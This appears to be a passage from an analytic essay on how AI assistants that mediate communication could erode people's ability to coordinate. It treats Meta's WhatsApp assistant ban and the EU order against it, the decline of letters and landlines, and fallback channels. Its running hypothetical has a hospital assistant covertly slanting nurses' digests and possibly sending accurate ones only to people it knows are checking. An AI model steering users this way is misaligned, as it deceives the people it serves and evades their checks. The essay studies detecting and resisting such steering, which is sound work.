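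Steering also reduces b. Beth reads in her digests that only about 100 colleagues would refuse, so even if she suspects a modest error, she has little hope that the true number is high enough to matter. The intermediary can also raise c by moving the original messages behind another menu. It doesn't need to stop Beth from checking, and a few extra minutes are unlikely to make her suspicious.

Blocking a channel also gives people information. Most of the Egyptian activists whom Aouragh and Alexander interviewed took the shutdown as a sign that the government felt threatened, and the people it cut off could soon tell that others were cut off too. A person who discovers that an AI is steering a channel may at first be the only one who knows, since her colleagues' screens look normal.

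Iran's shutdown of June 2025 was partly covert. The authorities stopped about 90% of international traffic but left the routes in place, so some monitoring systems abroad still showed the country as connected. People in Iran noticed because their apps had stopped working. An AI intermediary's steering is hidden from its users, so the evidence from shutdowns almost certainly makes the fourth premise look stronger than it is for such an intermediary. The Beijing experiment is a closer comparison, though even those students could have known that China censors the news.

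### What could make the nurses check

The nurses might notice a contradiction by chance. If the digests were right that 100 of the 400 would refuse, a nurse who asked five colleagues at random would find four or more refusers less than 2% of the time. If 240 would refuse, this would happen about a third of the time. Many nurses could find strong evidence against the digests in an ordinary week. But people mostly talk to friends, and Beth could easily conclude that her friends are unusual. She also has to ask them, which is uncomfortable when she thinks most people disagree with her.

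A crisis can lead people to seek out more information. Chang, Hobbs, Roberts and Steinert-Threlkeld found in 2022 that more people in China got around censorship during the first coronavirus lockdowns, and that they also read about sensitive subjects unrelated to the virus. The announcement of a new rota might have a similar but smaller effect. Nurses who wanted to know exactly how their shifts would change might open the original messages and discover the refusals. This is most likely in the first few days, before they come to believe from the digests that the matter is settled.

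The assistant might also break down. Without digests for a day, the nurses would have to read their own messages and exchange phone numbers, and some would keep doing so afterwards, as the Instagram users kept their VPNs. An owner who uses the assistant to steer people therefore has an extra reason to keep it reliable.

If a former employee or a journalist published evidence that the assistant had slanted its digests, every nurse would have a reason to check and would know that her colleagues had one too. Steering would then be almost as obvious as blocking, but this depends on someone outside the hospitals finding out in time.

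The nurses have most control over routine checks, which don't depend on anyone being suspicious. Chen and Yang's quizzes similarly gave students a reason to read the news before they knew it was worth reading. The union could ask two nurses each week to compare a digest with the original messages and post the result on the noticeboards. If each nurse remembered four times out of five, only 4% of weeks would pass without a check. With 400 nurses taking turns, each would spend 20 minutes on this about once every four years. In the week of a vote, the union could ask two nurses a day.

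The union should draw the names from a hat on the day and keep them out of everyone's calendars. The assistant writes a separate digest for each nurse, so if it knew which two were checking, it could send accurate digests only to them.

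## Why communication gathers on a few AI platforms

The nurses' weekly check works only while they can read the original messages outside the assistant and can warn colleagues who still read something besides their digests. The reply's fifth premise is that such alternatives will remain as more communication moves onto AI platforms. That premise could fail even if nobody bans the alternatives, because people may stop maintaining them.

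### The rising cost of staying out

Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss network effects, which make a service more useful to each user as more people use it. They argue that once AI systems carry much of a society's conversation and entertainment, people who avoid them lose social contact, and lose more as others join. They add that some parts of culture might eventually be open only to people who use AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

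In the nurses' case, a few might start using an assistant to save time. They answer messages there first, which gives their colleagues a reason to join. The hospital sees that most staff use the assistant and stops printing the rota. A nurse who dislikes the assistant now hears about changes to her shifts a day late, so she installs it too. Eventually the old group chat is so quiet that nobody opens it. Each of these decisions is reasonable, and the assistant's owner need not have planned any of them.

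Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures that draw communication onto AI platforms. AI can supply patience and affection that many people can't easily get from each other. Societies also take time to develop what they call cultural "antibodies", a broad understanding of a new technology's risks, so people may come to depend on a platform before they understand those risks.

People might need AI for most communication and still have dozens of competing AIs to choose from, just as someone who needs a lawyer can choose among many. Network effects favour a single company only when the users of different services can't reach each other. Email is more useful the more people have it, but no company owns it, because a Gmail user can write to an Outlook user. The nurses' alternatives are in more danger if AI platforms turn out to work like messaging apps, most of which don't let their users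 message people on other apps.

### How a lead becomes a monopoly

A small model shows how quickly a closed platform can take over. Suppose everyone uses either an AI platform or an older channel. A share x of people use the AI platform. Being able to reach everybody is worth b, and the AI platform is more convenient by an amount c. A person gets c + bx from the AI platform and b(1 − x) from the older channel, so she prefers the AI platform when

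x > 1/2 − c/(2b).

Above that share, each person who joins the platform makes joining more attractive to the rest, until everyone has joined. Below it, the platform shrinks until nobody is left. The table sets b = 1.

| Convenience advantage c | Share at which the platform starts to win everyone | Share who must leave together to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 80% |
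| 1 | Any share at all | Everyone |

With c = 0.2, the hospitals' assistant would need 160 of the 400 nurses before the rest followed, but with c = 0.6 it would need only 80. A better product can therefore tip a group even if no one in it has changed their mind about anything. At a 30% share, the platform loses users if c is 0.2 and gains them if c is 0.6, and an overnight update might be enough to raise c from one to the other.

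The last column matters more for the reply. Once all 400 nurses use the platform, a nurse who leaves alone loses both its convenience and her contacts there. If c is 0.2, all 240 nurses who would refuse the rota would have to leave together just to reach the point at which others might follow. They would also have to organise this on the platform itself.

The model exaggerates in one respect, because it assumes that everyone cares equally about reaching everyone else. Suppose Beth regularly messages 20 people, and 13 of them stay with the older channel. Only 35% of her contacts use the AI platform, so with c = 0.2 she also stays with the older channel, even if 90% of the hospital has moved. Close-knit groups can resist switching for a long time, though a group that only talks to itself can't tell the other hospitals about the count.

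### Second channels under a dominant platform

Most people don't have to choose one channel. They keep several messaging apps, a habit that economists call multi-homing. Suppose that a share h of people can be reached only on the second channel, and that keeping it up costs each user k in time and attention. A user of the main platform keeps the second channel as long as

b × h > k.

Let b = 1 and k = 0.05, and suppose that 24 of the 400 nurses (6%) refuse to use the hospital's assistant and can be reached only on an old messaging app. The other 376 keep the app to reach them, so all 400 nurses can still contact each other there. Someone who looked only at the assistant's 94% share would greatly underestimate how many nurses still have the app.

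Suppose eight of the 24 retire or switch to the assistant. The remaining 16 are only 4% of the nurses, so the other 384 no longer find the app worth keeping and delete it. The app used to reach everybody, but now it reaches only those 16, most of whom will soon join the assistant too. Before the deletions, the assistant's share had risen only from 94% to 96%, which probably wouldn't have seemed like a warning.

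Keeping the old app is more work for some people than for others, so they would not all leave on the same day. But each departure makes the app less useful to those who remain, so the decline could still speed up. A nurse who deletes the app saves herself time, but everybody loses a way of checking the digests. She has little reason to consider that loss, especially if she trusts her digest.

The same arithmetic gives the nurses an easy defence. If 21 of them refuse to use anything but the old app, the other 379 have a reason to keep it. The union could get a similar effect by posting something on the old app that members want and can't find elsewhere, such as offers to swap shifts.

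### Why AI may strengthen the pull

Ordinary messaging apps already have network effects. AI adds some reasons to settle on one provider, beginning with the information an assistant has about its user. An assistant with two years of Beth's messages can tell which Sarah she means and match how she writes to her ward manager. Suppose a rival would save her five minutes a week, but she would need ten hours to give it the same information. She would need 120 weeks to make up the time she spent switching. If she could transfer her history in half an hour, she would need only six. The barrier to switching therefore depends heavily on whether companies let people take their histories with them.

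Agents that act through a person's other accounts create a different kind of dependence. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta has a competing agent called Muse. Such an agent doesn't need to own any channel. It also makes several channels easier to keep, since the user no longer has to check each app. The user could then have more apps but only one independent channel, because a single agent would read them all.

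Unwanted contact may also push people toward a few AI platforms. AI makes it easy to write convincing scams and place calls in cloned voices. Suppose Beth gets ten calls a week from numbers she doesn't know, and one is from a colleague. If the unwanted calls rise from nine to 27, only one call in 28 will be worth answering, and she has good reason to let an AI screen them. The colleague then has to get past the screen or contact her through a platform that verifies his identity. As more genuine callers move to such platforms, fraud makes up a larger share of the remaining phone calls, which gives other people a reason to screen theirs too.

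The desire for protection could plausibly draw people to AI platforms, but how strongly is uncertain, because people can also protect themselves without AI, for example by answering calls only from approved numbers.

### Chatbot users and mediated messages

The largest AI services have so many users that the erosion argument can look nearly complete. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. These figures can't be converted into market shares, because one counts weekly users and the other monthly users, and many people use both services.

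User totals also measure something different from x in the model. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe isn't using it to communicate with anyone else. If she asks it to reword a message to her sister, it mediates that message. If an agent reads her sister's reply and answers for her, it mediates the whole exchange. Only the last two uses affect coordination directly, but user totals don't separate them from uses like the first.

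Figures for personal agents are a closer measure, and they are much smaller. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. That is about one person in 38. If accounts were spread at random, about 5% of pairs would include at least one account holder, and some account holders would not let Muse handle their messages. This level of adoption is well below the tipping points in the table, although it has grown quickly.

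WhatsApp, by contrast, carries messages between more than three billion people. It encrypts them between phones, so Meta can't normally read or reword them on the way. In 2025 it began offering some users AI summaries of unread messages. Meta says it can't see the messages when it produces these summaries, but the AI still determines their wording. A platform with WhatsApp's network effects and an assistant that most of its users relied on would be much closer to the intermediary in the erosion argument than any chatbot on its own.

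### How Meta shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp

The owner of such a platform may also be able to decide which assistants its users can reach. Until January 2026, people in Europe could message ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp. These assistants used the WhatsApp for Business API, which connects a company's own systems to WhatsApp. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 50 million people who used ChatGPT this way.

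On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced new terms that banned general-purpose assistants from the WhatsApp interface. When the ban took effect on 15 January 2026, it left Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority had extended an existing investigation of Meta to the new terms on 25 November, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. Italy and Brazil both secured exemptions for their own users. The European Commission opened an investigation on 4 December and warned Meta in February 2026 that it might impose a temporary order.

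On 4 March, Meta let rivals back in for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, said the fee was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Ribera (2026), *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). In May, Meta offered a month of free access (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). It had paused its new policy by the time the Commission ruled (Crofts (2026), *Meta gets EU interim injunction to keep WhatsApp open for AI bots*).

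The Commission issued its order anyway on 9 June. It gave Meta five working days to readmit rival assistants free of charge, on the terms that applied before the ban. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties. The Commission had issued an interim order like this only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

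The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that Meta had dominated Europe's consumer messaging market since at least January 2023 and had abused that position by closing an interface it had previously opened to others. The Commission also found a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition between AI assistants. *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the finding of dominance rests partly on network effects, which make it hard for users to leave. It adds that regulators can more easily prove abuse when a company withdraws access than when it never granted any. A platform that had excluded rival assistants from the start might therefore have been harder to challenge.

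Ribera gave the reason for acting quickly that the model suggests. She said that without the order, the market "could have tipped" before the investigation finished.

*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for. Meta had argued earlier that the interface was not a key way for chatbots to reach people. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, it rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban, and that the fees had restored meaningful access.

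Meta's argument that chatbots can reach people without WhatsApp has some force for ChatGPT. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the 50 million on WhatsApp were about 6% of them, and they could use ChatGPT's own app instead. The argument is weaker for a small newcomer that few people would think of downloading. Newcomers are also the rivals most likely to disappear during a long investigation.

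Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal does not automatically suspend such an order, so Meta has to comply unless the court rules otherwise. According to Steptoe, the court suspended a similar order within a few months after the Commission imposed it on the data company IMS Health in 2001, and the Commission later withdrew it. Steptoe noted in July that the deadline had passed without public confirmation that rivals were back on WhatsApp. When the Commission published its decision in October, the order was still formally in force and the main investigation was unfinished.

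Meta's ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp never affected ordinary messages between people. It made getting a second opinion slightly more awkward, because someone who wanted to ask a rival chatbot about a WhatsApp message had to copy it into another app instead of forwarding it. Roberts's work on Chinese censorship suggests that even small inconveniences deter people. But restoring access doesn't make a rival fully independent of Meta, because a nurse who consults ChatGPT inside WhatsApp still relies on Meta to deliver her question and the answer.

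### Connecting rival messaging services

The EU has also tried to weaken network effects directly. Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act, its law on the largest platforms, requires the biggest messaging services to exchange messages with smaller ones that ask to connect. This requirement took effect in March 2024 for messages between two people. The law gave Meta until September 2025 to add group chats and until September 2027 to add calls. Steptoe points out that the article covers rival messaging services but not AI assistants, which is one reason the Commission used ordinary competition law against Meta.

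If this worked fully, a nurse on a small app could reach everyone on WhatsApp. Both services would offer the same network benefit, b, and people could choose between them on convenience alone. Some would still prefer the AI platform, but nobody would have to join it to stay in touch.

Interoperability seems to have done almost nothing to weaken WhatsApp's pull, because hardly any services have connected to it. WhatsApp announced its first two partners, BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025, 20 months after the duty to interoperate began. Both were little-known newcomers, and WhatsApp users had to turn the feature on to receive messages from either. Signal and Threema, two established apps that a wary user might choose, had said they would not connect because they could not protect users' privacy as well outside their own systems. Bellissens reports that the General Court confirmed on 3 June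 2026 that Messenger remains subject to the Digital Markets Act, but that ruling doesn't give any other service a reason to connect.

Interoperability makes it easier to leave a dominant platform, but people who stay may have fewer separate channels. People on the main platform keep a second app to reach others who use only that app. If WhatsApp could reach them too, h would fall to zero and WhatsApp users could delete the second app. Amira would keep her independent app, but Beth would read Amira's messages in WhatsApp, perhaps in a summary.

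### What could slow or reverse the trend

Network effects are weak for an assistant that people use alone. Beth gains little from a stranger's use of ChatGPT, so b is close to zero and she can pick whichever assistant suits her. She can also open an account with a second one in a minute. This helps explain why OpenAI and Google could both reach about a billion users. Companies can lose large leads in messaging too, as BlackBerry Messenger did to WhatsApp. But its users moved from one company's closed service to another's, which is little help to someone looking for an independent channel.

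New AI companies keep appearing. Ribera counted about 6,700 AI start-ups in Europe, and half of those that complained about WhatsApp were American. But these start-ups may not reach many people, because phones and messaging apps come with their makers' own assistants already installed.

Regulators are trying to change that. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to features of its Android phones as its own assistant, Gemini. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that Google has until 1 August 2027 to implement most of the measures. Competition law can be slow. Kirkwood cites a study in which investigations lasted almost four years on average, and the Commission's case over Google's shopping service ran from 2010 to 2024. The WhatsApp order was quick by comparison, coming less than eight months after Meta announced its ban.

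These measures preserve a choice between AI companies. They do little for channels without AI, and giving more assistants access to people's phones could increase the share of messages that an AI reads. The choice still helps the nurses, because several assistants with different owners are harder to corrupt than one, even though they share some errors.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a broader objection that accounts such as that of Kulveit and colleagues treat society as a passive recipient of technology. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would limit it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and sometimes fight. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters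 went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals, whose jobs AI now threatens, may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects different political systems to take different paths, which would make a single worldwide outcome less likely.

The WhatsApp case partly supports Jedlička, since complaints from rivals and action by regulators made Meta retreat within months. But Meta's ban was obvious to everyone it affected. Jedlička draws on reactance theory, which holds that people resist when they feel someone is taking away a freedom they value. A nurse who deletes an old app because few people use it has lost a channel without anyone taking it from her, so she may not feel there is anything to resist.

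The model gives a rough idea of how strong resistance would have to be. Suppose people dislike dominance, so that the AI platform's value to each of them falls by r × x. The platform then wins everyone once its share passes (b − c)/(2b − r). With b = 1, c = 0.2 and r = 0.4, the tipping point rises from 40% to 50%. If the platform already has everyone, half of its users, rather than 60%, would have to leave together to reverse its success. For people to leave one by one, r would have to exceed b + c, or 1.2, meaning they disliked the platform's dominance more than they valued all their contacts and the convenience combined. Resistance is therefore much more likely to succeed when people organise it.

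Jedlička accepts that the gradual path could continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He is right that this leaves the outcome open. But the organised resistance he describes depends on people finding out how many others would join them, and an intermediary can distort that information. While 24 holdouts keep the old app running, all 400 nurses can use it to plan a move away from the assistant. If they wait until only 16 are left, they will have to plan the move where the assistant can see it or start again by talking in the canteen.

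## Whether little-used channels stay usable

If the old messaging app disappears, the nurses can still meet in the canteen, telephone each other or pin up a notice. But a channel can be legal and physically possible and still fail when people need it. The service may have closed or become too expensive, people may be out of practice, or nobody may expect to find anyone else there. Fallback capacity is the equipment, skill and habit people need to carry on through another channel when the usual one fails or they distrust it.

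Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only when people have lost every realistic way of regaining their influence. A phone tree that nobody has tried for ten years may seem like a way to regain influence but not be a realistic one.

### Fixed costs and fewer users

A network that costs 100 million a year to run costs each user 10 if it has 10 million users, and 100 if it has 1 million. Each user's share rises slowly at first, from 10 to about 11 when the first million users leave, but it jumps from 50 to 100 when the number falls from 2 million to 1 million. Each departure gives the remaining users another reason to leave, until the owner closes the network.

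Denmark's postal service carried nearly 1.5 billion letters a year at its peak and 110 million in 2024, according to Semafor's *Danish postal service stops delivering letters after 400 years* (2025). *Denmark's postal reform*, an article from the UPU, the United Nations postal agency, puts the 2025 figure at around 90 million, or about 15 per person. In 2023 the state paid the national operator, PostNord, an estimated 150 million kroner to maintain nationwide service, or about one krone per letter. A law that took effect in January 2024 ended the requirement for a state-designated letter carrier, and PostNord delivered its last letter on 30 December 2025.

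Danes can still send letters through DAO, a private company that delivers them along with newspapers, magazines and parcels, so revenue from letters no longer has to cover the whole delivery round. But prices have risen, and News On AIR's *Denmark closes 400-year postal tradition as digital communication makes physical mail uneconomical* (2025) reports that 1,500 public mailboxes are gone, so people have to take their letters to a shop. About a third of Danish fundraising charities had relied on PostNord and faced disruption or higher costs, according to UK Fundraising's *Denmark’s postal service ends letter deliveries this month* (2025).

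Britain will close its old telephone network on 31 January 2027. The programme began with more than 16 million lines to move, and a former head of Openreach, the company that runs most of them, described the network as "falling to bits" with no spare parts available (ISPreview). About 1 million lines were left at the end of October 2026, some 300,000 of them in business premises (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach warn 1 million analogue UK phone lines yet to make digital*). They include emergency phones in lifts, fire alarms and circuits that nobody has documented. Ofcom, the communications regulator, counts lines and doesn't know how many businesses the closure affects (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

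Households that miss the deadline will move to a temporary emergency service. Openreach will charge phone companies at least £35 a month per line for it, before they add their own costs, according to Jackson (2026), in *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*. The last users will therefore pay more for a more limited service. Euronews' *One million UK customers at risk as end of analogue phone line* (2026) reports that the European Commission wants copper networks across the EU to close by 2035.

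For most people, the replacement is a handset plugged into a broadband router. The old network powered a plain handset from the telephone exchange, so it kept working during a power cut. The new handset stops working when the router loses power or the broadband fails, and messaging apps on the home connection stop working at the same time.

Letters and landlines both survived by sharing another service's equipment, which cuts costs but means they can fail along with that service. This matters less for Danish letters because if DAO's vans stop, people lose letters and parcels but can still telephone. AI assistants also don't rewrite sealed letters in transit.

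### Practice

People stop using a channel long before its owner closes it. Ofcom's *Communications Market Report 2026* shows that calls from British landlines and mobiles fell by 7% in 2025, to 164 billion minutes. Landline calls fell by 19%, a rate that would halve them in a little over three years. Mobile calls fell by 4.6% in the year to the first quarter of 2026 (Ofcom's *Telecommunications market data update Q1 2026*).

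Britons are keeping up the skill of talking at a distance, but they increasingly practise it on platforms whose owners also sell AI assistants. TelecomLead's *Ofcom launches review on regulation of wholesale call markets* reports that in 2024 they spent 415 billion minutes on calls through WhatsApp, Zoom, Microsoft Teams and similar services, more than twice the total for ordinary calls.

People are also choosing text over ordinary calls. In a 2023 YouGov survey cited in DW's *The telephone at 150* (2026), 40% of people in several countries preferred text messages for personal communication, 29% mobile calls and 3% landline calls. The psychologist Amit Kumar told DW that people expect calls to be more awkward than they turn out to be. People who avoid calling never find this out, so they stay reluctant.

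Ignoring unknown callers could be enough to stop the nurses. YPulse's *Don’t call—Gen Z globally is on DND* (2026) reports a survey in which 74% of people aged 18 to 30 said they ignored calls from unknown contacts. If the 150 nurses who don't have the ward representative's number saved did the same, only 39 would answer, and she needs at least 61. That would be true even if every phone worked and no AI screened the calls. More would probably answer in practice, because many of the nurses are over 30 and people don't always do what they tell a survey. She could also reach more of them by asking a friend of each nurse to ring.

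Reliance on AI may weaken other skills. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading comprehension experiment with 168 people, about half of whom had help from an AI at first. Everyone did the last three problems alone, and those who had used the AI solved 76% of them, compared with 89% for the others. The AI users also skipped more problems.

Beth would face a fairly similar situation if she had to work through forty messages without a digest. But the experiment measured people just after they lost the AI, when they may have been more impatient than incapable. It can't show whether months of reliance do lasting damage.

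Evidence over longer periods comes from medicine, and it conflicts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of doctors who had used AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

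A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using the AI and in 27.2% after losing it. Given the uncertainty, the results are consistent with a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%. A large loss of skill is therefore less likely, but a moderate one is still possible.

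Neither result applies directly to communication. Spotting growths is a narrow visual task. Nurses talk to patients and colleagues on every shift, so they won't forget how to hold a conversation. They are more likely to lose the communication skills that an assistant exercises for them, such as reading a long thread to the end, chairing a meeting or telling a manager bluntly that they refuse.

Newcomers may never acquire some of these skills. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) uses students' accounts to describe how people learn to write professional messages without AI. A student drafts a message, notices that the tone is wrong, finds an example of how someone else handled it and tries again. The reply gives her a little more confidence. A student who has an AI write the message can skip most of these steps. The paper presents a model of learning and doesn't measure how much skill anyone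 lost, but the model suggests that a ward's youngest nurses could need the most practice.

### Knowing where the others will turn

A working channel can be useless if people think it no longer exists. When PostNord announced that it was leaving the letter business, some Danes thought letter delivery was ending altogether, a transport official told the Universal Postal Union (UPU). Someone who believes this won't post a letter or check for one.

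In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth worked as a meeting place because each person expected the other to think of it, rather than because of any special equipment.

Suppose the assistant fails, or the nurses stop trusting it, and the 240 who would refuse the rota look for one another. They have five working alternatives: the canteen, the noticeboard, the union office, the old app and the telephone. If they spread evenly, only 48 turn to each. For any nurse to find the 150 others she wants, at least 63% of them have to pick the same channel. Adding a sixth alternative would make this harder unless they had agreed which to use first.

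Agreeing once is not enough, because people forget and new staff arrive. People must also believe that the others remember. Suppose the nurses once agreed to meet in the canteen at six on the first evening of any dispute, and 80% of the 240 still remember. That would bring 192 people, which is plenty. But if each guesses that only half the others remember, she expects about 120 and may stay home.

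Publicity alone may not create this kind of knowledge. Age UK's *Landline Switch-Off* (2026) reports a survey for the phone company Phonely, which found that 58.7% of Britons over 50 didn't know the old telephone network was closing. A similar survey two years earlier found much the same. Phonely sells replacement phone services, so it gains from alarm about the closure, but some BT customers also ignored letters, emails, calls and texts for two years, according to Telecompaper's *BT says over 95% of customers have migrated to digital landlines*. BT then tried pausing these customers' broadband while leaving their landlines on, and later expanded the trial. Losing a service seems to get attention that a warning doesn't, as it did when China blocked Instagram.

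### Keeping a fallback alive on purpose

**Paper plans.** In October 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to keep their plans for a cyberattack on paper or offline, including how staff would communicate without work email. Printing a plan costs almost nothing, and revising it might take a manager a few hours a year. There is some evidence that paper can work. When an attack disabled the computers of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, staff carried on with pen and paper, and some plants brought back retired workers who remembered the older methods. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of pounds, and nobody can say how much worse it would have been without paper.

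Such plans take effect during outages, so steering by an AI would not trigger them. The nurses could instead tie their plan to an event, such as any proposed change to their contracts, and then count opinions by hand whether or not they suspected steering.

Drills take up working time, and in a hospital they can disrupt care. The best evidence for them comes from the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England in May 2017. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan but had not tested it locally, so it wasn't clear at first who should lead. Many organisations had lost their email, and staff shared information on their own phones, partly through WhatsApp. Staff improvised this channel within hours, which is encouraging, but it depended on a commercial platform and on people already having one another's numbers.

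Drills with a backup channel can help against steering if people compare its information with the main channel's. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly for fear that an enemy could interfere with satellite positioning. Sailors can detect a false satellite position by checking it against the stars or, near shore, against the bearings of landmarks. The course took only a few hours, and its graduates may not be able to do this years later.

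**Legal rights to offline service.** Denmark's postal law protects deliveries to blind people and small islands, and lets the minister appoint a carrier if the market fails. In its own assessment of the reform after two years, the government told UPU that it had not needed to use that power, that complaints were stable and that it was paying less compensation than before. In 2024, the Brussels region of Belgium adopted a broader rule requiring public offices to offer contact in person, by telephone and by post as well as online.

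British phone companies must connect calls from one another's customers, under rules that Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) extends to March 2031. Without such rules, people might only be able to call others on the same network, as with messaging apps. Ofcom ended a separate duty on BT in April 2026 because it judged that the remaining rules were enough.

These laws are meant to promote competition or to protect people who can't go online, but they also help against steering because they keep a second channel open even if no one suspects the main one. The laws cost public money or raise prices for other customers. They can't make people use the second channel, and they don't stop an office from having an AI answer its phone.

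A printed contact list of 400 names and numbers fits on a few sheets of paper. The main drawback is privacy, since a lost copy exposes everyone's number. To limit this, each ward could hold only its own list and the numbers of people who link it to other wards. There seems to be little research on how well printed lists work, though the improvised messages during the WannaCry attack show why having numbers matters. A list helps against both outages and steering by the assistant, since people don't need the assistant to get the numbers.

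Lists go out of date. If 15% of the entries change each year, fewer than 90% are correct after about eight months, so the nurses would need to update theirs twice a year.

### A two-day drill

The nurses could test all of this by trying to reach 360 of the 400 (90%) within two days without the assistant. Even if all 40 they missed were willing to refuse the rota, they would have reached 200 of the 240 willing nurses, well above the 151 they need. If they reached only 300 and all 100 they missed were willing, they would have reached 140 willing nurses, too few for the refusal.

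Suppose 260 nurses work at least one shift during the two days, and ward representatives speak to 247 of them in person. Another 140 are off duty. Fourteen volunteers call ten of them each from the printed list, which takes about an hour. If half of the calls succeed at each attempt, one round brings the number of nurses reached to 317, two rounds to 352 and three to about 369, or 92%. But if a fifth of the phone numbers are wrong, three rounds reach only about 345, and the drill fails. It also fails if the same people ignore calls from an unfamiliar number in every round.

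The message should include a figure, and the volunteers should read the message from a sheet. A nurse should count as reached only if she can repeat it. The volunteers should also write down whom they missed and why.

| Why the drill missed someone | What to change |
|---|---|
| Nobody had her current number | Ask for it in person on her next shift |
| She ignored an unknown caller | Give her the volunteer's number beforehand, or have a friend ring |
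| The volunteer forgot or felt too awkward to ring | Name a deputy and let new volunteers practise in pairs |
| She heard about the drill but didn't know whom to answer | Print one name and one meeting place on the back of her rota |
| She repeated the wrong figure | Shorten the message and have her read it back |
| She was ill or abroad | Agree on a colleague who will tell her when she returns |

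As described, this drill only prepares the nurses for an outage. To test for steering as well, they could send a real question, such as whether to move the shift handover by half an hour, and count the answers by hand. They could also discuss the question through the assistant and compare its digests with the count. A large difference would be a warning of steering. A match would be weaker evidence against it, since an owner who cared only about the rota would have no reason to distort opinions about the handover. As with the weekly checks, the assistant should not learn the dates in advance.

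The representatives should then post the result on every ward, along with the next meeting place. A nurse who reads on the noticeboard that her colleagues reached 369 of the 400 has a reason to go to the canteen and to expect the others there.
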